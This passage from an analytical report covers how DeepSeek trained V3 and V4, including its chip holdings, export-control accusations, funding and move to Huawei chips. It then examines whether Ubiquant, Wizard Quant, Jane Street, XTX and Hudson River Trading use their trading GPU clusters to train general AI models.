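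The 41 days also assume that every chip works on V3 continuously and none is used for trading. The earlier test with LLaMa-13B on 512 of these GPUs implied about 42 per cent rather than 30, which would cut the time to 29 days. That figure may not apply to V3, because LLaMa-13B is a small model that uses all its parameters for every token, while V3 is a mixture of experts and loads the network much more heavily.

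In most of its layers V3 has 256 blocks of parameters called experts, and each token uses only eight of them. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers. At every such layer, the data for a token has to travel to the GPUs that hold its experts, and the results have to travel back. Each H800 server also has fast NVLink connections between all its GPUs, and between servers each GPU can move about 50 gigabytes per second. Even so, DeepSeek's engineers found that the transfers took about as long as the calculations. They responded in two ways:

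- They limited each token to experts on at most four servers. Its data crosses the slower network once per server and then spreads out over NVLink.
- They wrote a schedule called DualPipe, which feeds batches of text into the model's pipeline from both ends. While the GPUs calculate for one batch, the data for another is in transit, so the transfers cost almost no extra time.

This works only while the transfers take no longer than the calculations. Each GPU in Fire-Flyer 2 had a network capacity of only about 3 gigabytes per second, a sixteenth of an H800's. An A100 also calculates more slowly and so needs less data per second, but at the speeds in the table it would still have had only between a fifth and a quarter of the H800's network capacity per operation. If V3 had sent the same data over that network, the transfers would have taken more than four times as long as the calculations,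 and the 41 days would have become about six months.

This estimate is crude, but a formula DeepSeek published later gives a similar answer. *DeepSeek-V4* states that one gigabyte per second of network speed is enough for every 6.1 trillion FLOP/s of computation in V4-Pro's experts. By that standard, 3 gigabytes per second can keep up with about 19 trillion FLOP/s, a fifth of the speed assumed for an A100. An H800's 50 gigabytes per second can keep up with about 300 trillion FLOP/s, close to what those chips achieved with V3.

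V3 did most of its matrix multiplication with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which in theory doubles the speed compared with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek would also have lost this speedup on High-Flyer's A100s, which don't support the format. Each of those chips had 40 gigabytes of memory, half as much as an H800.

The older cluster might still have been able to train a model as good as V3. Its owners would have designed a different model for it, perhaps with each token's experts on a single server. But the older cluster was probably worse than the H800 cluster for training V3, even though it had almost five times as many chips, so GPU count alone is a poor guide to what a firm can train.

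### What the older cluster did contribute

The trading firm's best-documented contribution is hardware for experiments. V3's widely quoted training cost of $5.576 million is its 2.788 million GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that this figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. Fire-Flyer 2 alone had cost about 25 times that figure.

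The A100s were well suited to trial runs, which usually involve many smaller models. DeepSeek is confirmed to have used them for the trials that preceded R1 and for DeepSeekMoE-16B, which An and colleagues used to test the cluster. V2, V3 and V4 all use versions of DeepSeekMoE-16B's design for dividing a model into experts. However, DeepSeek needed newer chips to test its 8-bit method before training V3. It ran those tests on two smaller models, for about a trillion tokens each.

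The software is easier to trace than the hardware. DeepSeek trained both its programming models and V3 with HAI-LLM, a framework for splitting a language model across many GPUs, which *DeepSeek-Coder* credits to High-Flyer and dates to 2023. V4's training framework builds on V3's. High-Flyer's engineers wrote their first tools for A100s, and the code remained in use through the move to H800s and then to whatever replaced them.

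Wei An, the first author of the Fire-Flyer 2 paper, is also among V3's authors, as is Liang. CSIS argues that trading was good preparation for this work, because high-frequency traders compete to react within billionths of a second and so learn to get the most out of their computers. Industry sources told the think tank that leading American AI laboratories recruit engineers from high-frequency trading firms.

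The argument is plausible, but a trader wants one small message to arrive as early as possible, while a training run needs to move enormous amounts of data steadily. A closer precedent for V3 is HFReduce, the communication library High-Flyer wrote when Nvidia's standard one ran badly on its servers. For V3 the engineers again wrote their own communication code, using Nvidia's low-level instructions to control how much of each chip handled transfers. Three years of running a cluster with too little bandwidth would have been good preparation for that work.

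The cluster also saved DeepSeek time, because the company could begin research on the day it opened without first convincing an investor or waiting for a delivery. If High-Flyer had had the same profits and engineers in 2023 but no A100s, it could still have bought the H800s and might well have produced V3, perhaps later. A firm with only the A100s seems much less likely to have produced it. But the engineers had developed their skills on the A100s, so their contribution can't be cleanly separated from the hardware's.

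### How many chips DeepSeek has

DeepSeek has described clusters it used for particular models, and those numbers are small. The best-known estimate of its total holdings is much larger. In January 2025 Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, wrote for the consultancy SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 "Hopper" GPUs, which it shared with High-Flyer. Hopper is the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China after the second export rule. CSIS reports SemiAnalysis's breakdown:

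| Chip | SemiAnalysis's estimate | Was it legal to sell to China? |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | until October 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | yes, at the time of the estimate |
| H100 | 10,000 | never |

The estimate is consistent with the V3 report because it covers all the GPUs the two firms could use, while the report's figure covers a single training run. DeepSeek also needed chips to serve its users. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how DeepSeek ran V3 and R1 for the public on H800s, with one group of 32 GPUs to process users' requests and another of 144 to generate the replies. In January 2025 DeepSeek's app was for a time the most downloaded on Apple's American store, and it must have needed many such groups. Patel and colleagues also mention job advertisements that promised access to tens of thousands of GPUs.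 The two firms therefore very likely had access to well over 2,048 GPUs in total.

In this estimate, whether DeepSeek broke the rules depends only on the 10,000 H100s. Patel and colleagues present the numbers as what they "believe", and CSIS attributes them to anonymous industry sources. Patel's consultancy sells its detailed chip data to clients, so outsiders cannot easily check it. It estimates that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion in total, but says it is "confident" only that spending on GPUs exceeded $500 million.

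CSIS points out that DeepSeek would have a reason to hide any H100s, because admitting to them would mean admitting to a breach of American law. In DeepSeek's favour, CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who observed that much of V3's engineering makes sense only for chips with slow links. This argument is weaker than it looks, because V3's limit of four servers per token reduces traffic between servers, and the H800's network for that traffic was as fast as an ordinary H100's.

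A better clue is the speed the engineers give for NVLink, 160 gigabytes per second. Nvidia specifies 200 in each direction for an H800 and 450 for an H100, so the figure fits the H800 well. The engineers also built their schedule around that speed. This is good evidence about the chips that trained V3, but it doesn't show what other hardware DeepSeek had.

American politicians and officials have made stronger accusations. In April 2025 the House of Representatives' select committee on the Chinese Communist Party alleged in its report *DeepSeek Unmasked* that DeepSeek used tens of thousands of restricted chips. The report's figures for the size of the stock came largely from published claims, including SemiAnalysis's, so it adds little independent support. In June 2025 an unnamed senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in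 South-East Asia to get round the controls. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

The accusation most relevant to V4 came in December 2025, when The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper. That report also relied on unnamed sources, and Nvidia said it had seen no evidence for the claim. Several separate anonymous accounts are stronger evidence than a rumour, and an official may have seen intelligence that the government will not publish. Still, nobody has produced a shipping record, an invoice or a photograph of the chips in a DeepSeek data centre.

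### Who paid, before and after 2026

Liang financed DeepSeek through High-Flyer until 2026, as Techzine's *Chinese AI lab DeepSeek is set to raise 6 billion euros* notes. High-Flyer is a private company, and its earnings and the amount it passed on to DeepSeek are not public. If SemiAnalysis is right about the $1.6 billion, the two firms came to own servers worth nearly twelve times the price of Fire-Flyer 2. In that case, trading profits would have mattered much more to DeepSeek than the hardware they had already paid for.

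In 2026 DeepSeek took outside money for the first time, raising more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. The figures discussed in April were at least $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion. Reuters reported the details of the funding round but could not verify them independently, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*.

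Liang reportedly put in about 20 billion yuan, roughly two fifths of the round and 20 times the cost of Fire-Flyer 2. Since he owns most of High-Flyer, much of this money probably also came from trading. The internet company Tencent was considering investing 10 billion yuan, and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion.

The terms left Liang in charge. Investors had to invest through a partnership that he manages, where they have no voting rights and cannot withdraw their money for five years. Only China's national AI investment fund invested directly in DeepSeek, and it has a vote and can sell at any time. Liang told investors beforehand that he would put research ahead of short-term profit. He had said much the same in 2023, when venture capital funds were not interested, but by 2026 he could offer investors a famous laboratory built with High-Flyer's money.

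### V4 and the turn to Huawei

The rule of thumb gives about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for V4-Pro's pre-training, three times as much as V3 and about a fiftieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. On the 2,048 H800s that trained V3, running at the same speed, this would have taken about 160 days. That is possible but slow for a laboratory trying to keep up, so DeepSeek probably used more chips or newer ones. DeepSeek itself judged V4-Pro's reasoning to be three to six months behind the best models.

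The Decoder describes V4 as running on Huawei chips. This refers to inference, the work of answering users once the model is finished, which is much easier to move to a new chip than training is. DeepSeek reports that its method for overlapping calculations and data transfers, tested on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips, made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a good conventional version did. These reports don't establish which chips were used to train the model.

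There has also been some progress with training. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, June 2026) reported that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips had adjusted all of V4-Pro's parameters in post-training, the shorter stage that turns a pre-trained model into a useful assistant. The claim came from the government of Shenzhen, Huawei's home city, which has an interest in the company's success. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical paper on the same kind of work, followed in July and is probably by the same team.

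Post-training took only 5,000 of the 2.788 million GPU-hours used to train V3, or 0.2 per cent, although laboratories now devote much more to it. Feng (2026), reporting on the same project in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, wrote that Chinese chipmakers had done well with inference but were struggling with training, a far more complex process.

DeepSeek has since put more work into supporting Huawei's chips. On 30 September 2026 it released versions of several of its main programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips, including those for multiplying matrices and for moving data between experts. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, see this as a trade. Huawei has no leading AI laboratory to prove that its chips can train and run top models, while DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". Money is unlikely to be the obstacle,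 since DeepSeek has had a $7.4 billion funding round. Washington has eased its limits on Nvidia's sales to China, according to Techzine, but Beijing wants to end the country's dependence on Western chips.

V5 will be the larger test. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces the plan to a 3 November report in the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily, which cited industry sources. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, adds that the newer Ascend 950 would be the main hardware throughout training. High-Flyer's engineers had adapted their software to awkward hardware before, but they were working with Nvidia chips, which thousands of other people also knew how to program. On Ascend, DeepSeek's engineers will have to do much more of the work themselves.

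## Ubiquant and Wizard Quant: other Chinese trading firms that train models

DeepSeek's success in January 2025 drew attention to other Chinese trading firms that might follow High-Flyer. Ubiquant (Jiukun in Chinese) has come closest. Its founders set up a research institute that released a family of coding models at the start of 2026 and a much larger general-purpose model that autumn. Wizard Quant (Kuande in Chinese, or "KD Investments" in some machine translations) has an ambitious laboratory but appears to have released no general-purpose model. Neither firm appears to have published how many GPUs it has, so it is unclear whether hardware from either trading business has been used for general AI.

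### Using AI to trade and training general models

Shen and Ranganathan reported in *After DeepSeek, Chinese fund managers beat High-Flyer's path to AI* (Reuters, early 2025) that most Chinese funds with AI laboratories used AI to process market data and generate trading signals, rather than trying to build another DeepSeek. Baiont Quant, for example, trades with no human intervention. Mingshi Investment Management was hiring computer scientists for its Genesis AI Lab to support research and investment. More than 20 retail fund companies had installed DeepSeek's model on their own systems, which takes far less hardware than training a model.

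AI trading can still use a lot of computing power. Baiont's chief executive, Feng Ji, told Reuters that AI could acquire a fund manager's 20 years of experience in two months on 1,000 GPUs. That is about 1.5 million GPU-hours, or roughly half of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Feng was promoting his firm, and his figures may be only illustrative. If they are roughly right, Liang understated the need when he said quantitative investing takes only "a few cards".

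Some funds also develop AI for use outside finance. Caixin's *How China's Quant Funds Became AI Incubators* (2025) separates firms that pre-train language models, including High-Flyer and Ubiquant, from firms that do the cheaper work of adapting existing models to one field. Beijing Renaissance Era, a fund that worked with research institutions on biomedicine, said AI had generated a new genetic hypothesis, and a paper on it was under review at *Nature*. Baiont was developing AI for local businesses to use in production and research. A firm can do such projects without owning a cluster that could train a frontier model.

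### Ubiquant's early AI work

Wang Chen and Yao Qicong, former researchers at the American investment firm WorldQuant, founded Ubiquant in Beijing in 2012. The firm began using AI in trading in 2018 and set up an AI laboratory between 2019 and early 2020 to look for new strategies. High-Flyer founded its AI research company at about the same time. By 2024 Ubiquant managed about $7.5 billion, roughly half of what High-Flyer had managed in 2021.

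In February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1, researchers at Ubiquant and Microsoft Research Asia published a paper claiming to have reproduced it. Their method, Logic-RL, was a form of reinforcement learning in which a program grades the model's answers using fixed rules. Caixin describes the result as evidence that complex reasoning can develop through this kind of training.

The paper is weak evidence that Ubiquant had much hardware, because DeepSeek had just published its method and other researchers could test it on an existing model without first training one of V3's size. Liu (2025) reports in *What Is the DeepSeek Effect?* that some insiders attributed the success to an intern and thought the work manageable.

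### IQuest-Coder-V1 and its corrected score

Ubiquant's founding team also created IQuest Research, which released IQuest-Coder-V1 on 1 January 2026, according to Alibaba Cloud's *九坤量化开源IQuest-Coder-V1,代码大模型进入“流式”训练时代*. Their relationship resembles that of High-Flyer and DeepSeek, though it is unclear how much of IQuest's funding comes from Ubiquant and how much from Ubiquant's founders.

*IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes models with 7, 14 and 40 billion parameters, trained on web text and code, including records of how software projects changed over time. A "Loop" version of the largest model passes its input through the same layers twice, which adds computation without adding parameters to store.

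The model first attracted notice for scoring 81.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. For each problem, a model receives a description of a fault and has to write a patch that passes the project's tests. The score would have put the 40-billion-parameter model slightly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 80.9 per cent, but the technical report, published in March 2026, gives 76.2 per cent.

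aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a technical review, explains the change. The developers had used outdated copies of the test environment, in which each project came with its full version history. That history included changes made after the fault was reported, so the model could look up the human programmers' solution. The developers repeated the test in the official environment and published the lower score. The difference amounts to 26 of the 500 problems.

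This was a known weakness of the test. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch deletes the later history before it tests a model and blocks internet access. Outdated files are a plausible innocent explanation for the mistake, and the developers corrected it, but they also measured the 76.2 per cent themselves. On 23 February, OpenAI stopped recommending the benchmark. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that test material has entered models' training data.

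Other tests in the technical report put the model further from the frontier. The table gives the best score of any 40-billion-parameter version, in per cent:

| Test | IQuest-Coder-V1 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.2 | 73.1 | 76.2 | 80.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming puzzles) | 81.1 | 83.3 | 91.7 | 87.1 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 52.5 | 23.8 | 46.3 | 47.5 |
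| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 33.0 | 46.4 | 54.2 | 59.3 |

IQuest-Coder-V1 beats all three rivals on the first version of Terminal-Bench but loses to all of them on the second. The rivals scored higher on the second version than on the first, even though the second is supposed to be harder, so the two sets of results probably come from different testing set-ups. The model's lead on the first version therefore deserves little weight. The report may also contain a copying error, because it gives the Loop model's "instruct" and "thinking" versions identical scores on SWE-bench Verified and two tests of general tool use, but different scores on both Terminal-Bench tests.

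IQuest-Coder-V1 was a strong coding model for its size. It was close to the best models at repairing known faults but well behind them on longer tasks, and it was too specialised to count as a frontier model.

### IQuest-Q1

The institute's next model, IQuest-Q1, was much more ambitious. IQuest Research released its weights in late September 2026, according to 新智元's *刚刚，320B中国开源黑马杀出！模型自己抓Bug，凶手是一个空格* (2026). In a press release the following month, IQuest Research (2026) described the model as trained from scratch, which would mean it was not adapted from another developer's model.

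Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *IQuest-Q1*, report that it is a mixture of experts with 320 billion parameters, of which 15 billion are active for any one token, and that they trained it on 29 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb for training compute gives:

6 × 15 × 10^9 × 29 × 10^12 ≈ 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP

This figure excludes reinforcement learning. It is about four fifths of the figure for DeepSeek's V3, just over a quarter of the figure for V4-Pro, and about 1/190 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Ubiquant's founders have therefore backed a model similar in scale to the one that made DeepSeek famous, but almost two years after it.

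The developers compared Q1 with six models on 30 tests, using published scores where they could and running the rest themselves. It beat V4-Flash, the smaller of DeepSeek's two V4 models, on 28. Claude Opus 5, released in July, had scores on 27 of the tests, and Q1 beat it on only two. A few of the results show how much the gap varied:

| Test | IQuest-Q1 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
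| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 93.3 | 93.4 | 94.6 |
| AutomationBench (tool use over many steps) | 52.7 | 50.3 | 45.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 57.5 | 79.2 | 64.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 39.2 | 54.9 | 49.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 22.7 | 53.9 | 37.3 |

Q1 is a serious general-purpose model, but on these results it was some way short of the frontier. It matched the leaders on science questions, where there was little room left to improve, but was far behind on the hardest command-line tasks. It accepts only text. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, so Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were no longer the newest models when Q1 came out.

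### What hardware Ubiquant could have used

There appears to be no public record of how many GPUs Ubiquant uses, whether it owns or rents them, or when it bought any. The technical reports give only indirect evidence.

The report on the coding models describes their training as a "multi-million GPU-hour" effort. That means at least two million hours, or about 12 weeks on 1,000 GPUs. Without the type of chip, the figure is a poor guide to training compute. At the speeds used earlier to compare DeepSeek's clusters, two million hours would yield about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP on H800s but 0.7 × 10^24 on A100s.

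There are two ways to estimate the GPU-hours used to train Q1. If its developers had H800s and matched the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, training on 29 trillion tokens would have taken about 2.1 million GPU-hours, or 43 days on 2,048 chips. The other estimate starts from a small experiment in which the developers taught a model to handle unfamiliar tools, using 2.35 billion tokens and 938.7 GPU-hours. If that model was the size of Q1, each GPU averaged about 63 trillion FLOP/s, and training Q1 at the same rate would have taken 11.6 million GPU-hours.

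The second estimate is probably too high, because short runs on unusual data tend to waste more of a chip's time, but the two give a rough range of 2.1 to 11.6 million GPU-hours. Spread over six months, that would occupy about 500 to 2,600 GPUs, plus more for failed runs and experiments. A firm could rent this many GPUs as easily as buy them, and the total is much smaller than High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s.

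Ubiquant's original trading hardware probably contributed little to Q1. Ubiquant set up its AI laboratory before the A100 came out, so its first chips were presumably older and poorly suited to a model of Q1's size. The firm could have bought A100s or H800s later, while their sale to China was legal, but there is no public evidence that it did. From what is known, Ubiquant's founders have followed High-Flyer's from trading into general AI, but it is unclear whether they also reused a trading cluster.

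### Wizard Quant

Much less is known about Wizard Quant. Shen and Ranganathan report that in early 2025 it advertised for leading AI researchers and engineers to join a laboratory that would "reshape the future of science and technology". That goal is much broader than better trading, so Wizard Quant at least wanted applicants to see the laboratory, which it calls the Intelligent Learning Lab, as more than a support team for its funds.

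It would be premature to count Wizard Quant as a second High-Flyer. By late 2026 its laboratory appeared to have released no general-purpose model. The laboratory may have built models that the firm keeps private, but an advertisement is weak evidence for that. How many GPUs Wizard Quant has, when it acquired them, and whether it owns or rents them also appear to be unpublished.

A fund in this position may not need its own cluster. Shen and Ranganathan report that the Shenzhen city government promised to raise 4.5 billion yuan (about $621 million) to subsidise hedge funds' use of computing power for AI. That is four and a half times what High-Flyer paid for its 10,000-GPU cluster, although the money was for many firms.

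### Why trading firms took this up

Money partly explains why trading firms train models. A representative of a trading firm told Caixin that Chinese venture capital and private equity funds prefer straightforward business models, and trading firms have filled some of the gap. Liu adds that a firm with a mature core business can support long research projects without showing quick results. Ubiquant could plausibly afford the training. If it charged its clients 1 per cent a year, $7.5 billion in assets would bring in $75 million. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3, Q1's main training run would have cost between $4 million and $23 million.

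Trading income can be unsteady. One of Ubiquant's funds lost 39 per cent in January 2022 and recovered part of the loss the next month. Profits do not explain why these particular firms trained general models, since many other profitable funds have not.

The firms could do this partly because quantitative trading already requires people who can fit models to large datasets, and their founders often have scientific or technical backgrounds. Trading firms can also pay for talent. In 2021 Ubiquant was offering up to $300,000 a year to new graduates in AI and computer science, and $1 million to experienced candidates. IQuest Research appears to have drawn on AI laboratories as well. *IQuest-Q1* cites a 2025 paper from the Chinese AI developer Moonshot AI on Muon, a training method that Q1 uses, and two of that paper's authors have the same names as members of the IQuest team.

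The evidence that regulation led these firms to train models is weaker. In May 2024, China's securities regulator issued rules that require algorithmic traders to report to the exchanges before they trade and place high-frequency trading under closer supervision. The rules took effect that October. Tighter limits on trading could make a second business more attractive. But High-Flyer had bought its cluster three years earlier and founded DeepSeek in 2023, and Ubiquant's AI laboratory was older than DeepSeek. As the rules tightened in April 2024, Ubiquant was reportedly planning an office in the United States, which suggests it wanted to keep trading. At most, the rules probably encouraged firms that already had the staff and an interest in AI.

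Imitation fits the timing better. Ubiquant's paper on R1's methods, Wizard Quant's advertisement and much of the other recruitment came within a few months of DeepSeek's success. But part of the apparent wave may be a change in how firms present themselves. At an investor roadshow after DeepSeek's rise, the fund manager UBI Quant emphasized that it had set up an AI laboratory several years before. Such laboratories were not new, but they could now help a fund attract clients and staff.

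## Jane Street, XTX Markets and Hudson River Trading: large clusters that stay in trading

The founders of High-Flyer and Ubiquant moved from trading into general AI, but most trading firms with large clusters have not. Jane Street and XTX Markets each have more GPUs than High-Flyer had in 2021, and Hudson River Trading (HRT) probably does too. As of late November 2026, none of the three appeared to have released a frontier model or any other large general-purpose model.

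XTX, a London firm, is the closest match to High-Flyer. Alex Gerko, who has a doctorate in mathematics, founded it in 2015, the year Liang co-founded High-Flyer, and owns about 75 per cent of it, according to Caproasia. In 2024 XTX had 20,000 GPUs, a mixture of A100s and older V100s. eFinancialCareers cites an estimate that about 10,000 were A100s, about as many as High-Flyer had in Fire-Flyer 2. Both firms were controlled by their founders, but only High-Flyer started an AI developer.

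### How much hardware the firms have

Most of what is known comes from the firms' own websites and job advertisements, which McMurray, in *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked*, compared in October 2026. He notes that more computing power makes a firm a more interesting employer, so the firms have a reason to sound impressive. Every description of GPUs in this table is the firm's own:

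| Firm | GPUs | Owned or rented |
|---|---|---|
| XTX Markets | "over 25,000" | owned |
| Jane Street | "tens of thousands", with hundreds of thousands expected | both |
| Hudson River Trading | no count, but "larger than most national labs" | both |
| Jump Trading | "thousands of GPUs and TPUs" | apparently owned, at least in part |
| Susquehanna | "thousands", in a "rapidly growing cluster" | no rental deal known |
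| Citadel Securities | no count | rented from Google Cloud |

Only XTX gives even an approximate GPU count. Jane Street's phrase could mean 20,000 or 90,000, and Jump and Susquehanna may well have fewer GPUs than High-Flyer had in 2021. Citadel Securities told Bloomberg that TPUs, Google's own AI chips, were four times as powerful as GPUs and 30 per cent cheaper, but that depends heavily on which GPUs it meant.

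XTX is also the clearest about owning its hardware. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Market Making* (2026), an XTX Markets slide deck, states that the firm owns and maintains all its computing resources, including A100s and newer H100s. For years it kept these machines in data centres around Europe. In November 2026 it opened its own data centre in Kajaani, Finland, and moved 717 petabytes of data there in six weeks, according to ServerNews' *Квант-трейдеры XTX Markets запустили в Финляндии собственный ЦОД мощностью 22,5 МВт* (2026). The building can supply 22.5 megawatts, about what Meta needed for the 16,384 GPUs that trained its largest Llama 3 model.

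XTX Markets (2025) announced plans to spend over €1 billion on the site and eventually put five data centres there. The Wall Street Journal's *The Billionaire Math Geek Who Turned AI Into a Money-Printing Machine* reports that XTX is building, while most financial firms rent, because it wants to keep training its models cheaply as AI companies compete for the world's data-centre space, and to make it harder for rivals to catch up.

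HRT started with its own machines and later rented others too. It has a data centre inside a Norwegian mountain, where fjord water cools the GPUs and then warms a salmon farm. When its own infrastructure reached its limit, it rented Nvidia B200 systems from the cloud company Lambda. HRT became a customer of CoreWeave, a larger cloud company, in March 2026 and signed a multi-year agreement with the company in August. CoreWeave's *Hudson River Trading to Build Next-Gen Research Platform* (2026) values the deal at several billion dollars and says a dedicated network will connect the rented GPUs to HRT's own.

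### Jane Street's expansion in 2026

Jane Street has made the largest known commitments. In April 2026 it agreed to spend about $6 billion on CoreWeave's cloud, including systems with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips, according to CoreWeave (2026). In September Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported a second deal with Crusoe worth about $13 billion over five years. Crusoe, like CoreWeave, moved into AI from cryptocurrency mining. Neither Jane Street nor Crusoe immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment on the deal.

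Jane Street already has a data centre in Dallas and has held early talks about building more. It was looking for another 100 to 200 megawatts, according to 杨's *报道：Jane Street拟自建数据中心以应对算力短缺*, which cites Bloomberg. Ron Minsky, who helps run the firm's technology group, said it had tens of thousands of GPUs, expected to have hundreds of thousands soon, and wanted ten times as much computing power overall.

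How many GPUs 100 megawatts can run depends on the chip. A Vera Rubin rack holds 72 GPUs and draws 190 to 230 kilowatts, according to AI Central's *Some Assembly Required*. If a fifth of the power goes to cooling and other overheads, 80 megawatts are left for the racks:

80,000 kW ÷ 230 kW × 72 ≈ 25,000 GPUs

80,000 kW ÷ 190 kW × 72 ≈ 30,000 GPUs

Without overheads, the range would be 31,000 to 38,000. Even 200 megawatts would therefore power well under 100,000 of these chips. To reach hundreds of thousands of chips, Jane Street would have to rent most of them or count many older ones that use less power.

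The Crusoe contract, which comes to $2.6 billion a year, gives another rough estimate. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* cites an index by the startup Liquid Compute, which put the price of renting a B300, an Nvidia chip from the generation before Vera Rubin, at $7.19 an hour in November 2026, up from $4.55 a year earlier. At those prices, $2.6 billion would pay for 41,000 to 65,000 B300s running all year. The true number could be above or below this range, because a large customer probably pays less than the index price but the contract also covers other infrastructure.

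At the lower estimate, the rented GPUs would provide as many GPU-hours in three days as DeepSeek used to train V3, and each hour would do more computation because the chips are faster. Jane Street could therefore train a model of V3's size many times over. It would still spend much less than the leading AI developers. Anthropic's computing costs were $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. If Jane Street's CoreWeave commitment also runs for five years, its two contracts together cost about $950 million a quarter, roughly a tenth as much.

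### What the firms compute

Minsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Jane Street's models predict a fair value for whatever the firm is trading. XTX forecasts prices for more than 53,000 shares, bonds, currencies and other instruments. A firm trains a model on records of past trades and orders, then simulates how a strategy based on the model's forecasts would have performed. If the strategy does well in the simulation, the firm trades with the model and keeps retraining it as new data arrives.

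Much of this resembles training a language model. Orders and trades arrive one after another, as words do, and a trading model learns to predict what comes next. Jane Street's *GPU Mode Hackathon*, the page for a programming contest the firm held, mentions an interest in "sequence models of all kinds". The engineering is similar too. Jane Street's *Machine Learning Performance Engineer*, a job advertisement, asks for knowledge of InfiniBand, NVLink and the methods GPUs use to combine their results, which DeepSeek's engineers also needed.

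The trading firms describe models that learn from market data to forecast prices. Such models could not hold a conversation, so Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI* is misleading when it calls them large language models. Jane Street's *Exploring new frontiers in machine learning* says the firm builds on the latest language-model research but invents its own architectures for trading.

Market data is mostly noise, which makes it much harder to learn from than text. As an illustration, suppose a model's forecasts have a correlation of 0.01 with the price changes that follow, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. A firm that trades millions of times might still profit from that. But among *n* independent observations, luck alone typically produces a correlation of about 1/√*n*. For the real effect to be twice that size, the researcher needs:

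*n* = (2 ÷ 0.01)² = 40,000 observations

Even then, a researcher who tests 1,000 worthless models in the same way can expect about 23 of them to pass by luck. According to XTX's slides, a powerful model will "confidently" find patterns in pure noise. A strategy can therefore look excellent on old data but lose money in the market, so researchers have to run many careful simulations.

Markets also change. A pandemic, an election or a new regulation can make old patterns useless, whereas the grammar in a ten-year-old book is still correct. A firm's own trades move prices, and competitors adapt. Alex Davies, Jump's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that a perfect prediction method would stop working once a firm used it, because the market would change in response. Trading firms therefore have a reason to keep retraining their models, and they continue to need GPUs to do it.

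The need for speed limits how large trading models can be. Some of Jane Street's strategies have to respond within 100 nanoseconds, which is too fast for a large neural network. Marc Khoury of HRT says that large models can predict prices a minute ahead but are too slow for the predictions to be profitable. He looks for the best compromises between accuracy and speed. Speed matters less for longer trades, and Bloomberg's *More Risk, Less Speed* (2025) reports that HRT increasingly holds positions for days or even weeks. A firm that trades this way has more use for large models, and so for the kind of hardware AI developers buy.

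Unlike Fire-Flyer 2, the newest trading clusters could train a language model with little or no refitting. HRT is renting B200 and Vera Rubin systems, which Nvidia designed with large AI models in mind. To build a language model, HRT would mainly need people who had built one before and a reason to take the GPUs away from trading.

### Why they have not followed High-Flyer

Trading profits are one such reason to leave the GPUs where they are. XTX made a profit of $2.3 billion in 2025. If it had 25,000 GPUs running all year, that comes to:

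$2.3 billion ÷ (25,000 × 8,760 hours) ≈ $10.50 per GPU-hour

This is more than the rent on a B300, even though XTX's A100s and H100s are older and slower. XTX's profit is also what was left after costs, while a GPU owner has to pay for power, buildings and chips out of the rent. Jane Street made $10.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, some of it probably from investments. Even if it had 100,000 GPUs, the upper limit of "tens of thousands", that would be over $47 per GPU-hour. OpenAI lost $6.95 billion in the same quarter, according to Blockworks.

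These averages attribute to the GPUs money that also depended on traders, capital and connections to exchanges. The decision depends on how much the next GPU would earn, which is certainly less. Jane Street's contracts are better evidence of that amount, because a firm that agrees to pay billions of dollars for more capacity at close to market prices must expect to earn more than the rent by using it.

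In 2022, High-Flyer had idle GPUs on which it could start a language-model project. Minsky says a shortage of computing power at Jane Street holds back new ideas and experiments. A language-model project there would have to take GPUs from traders who want more.

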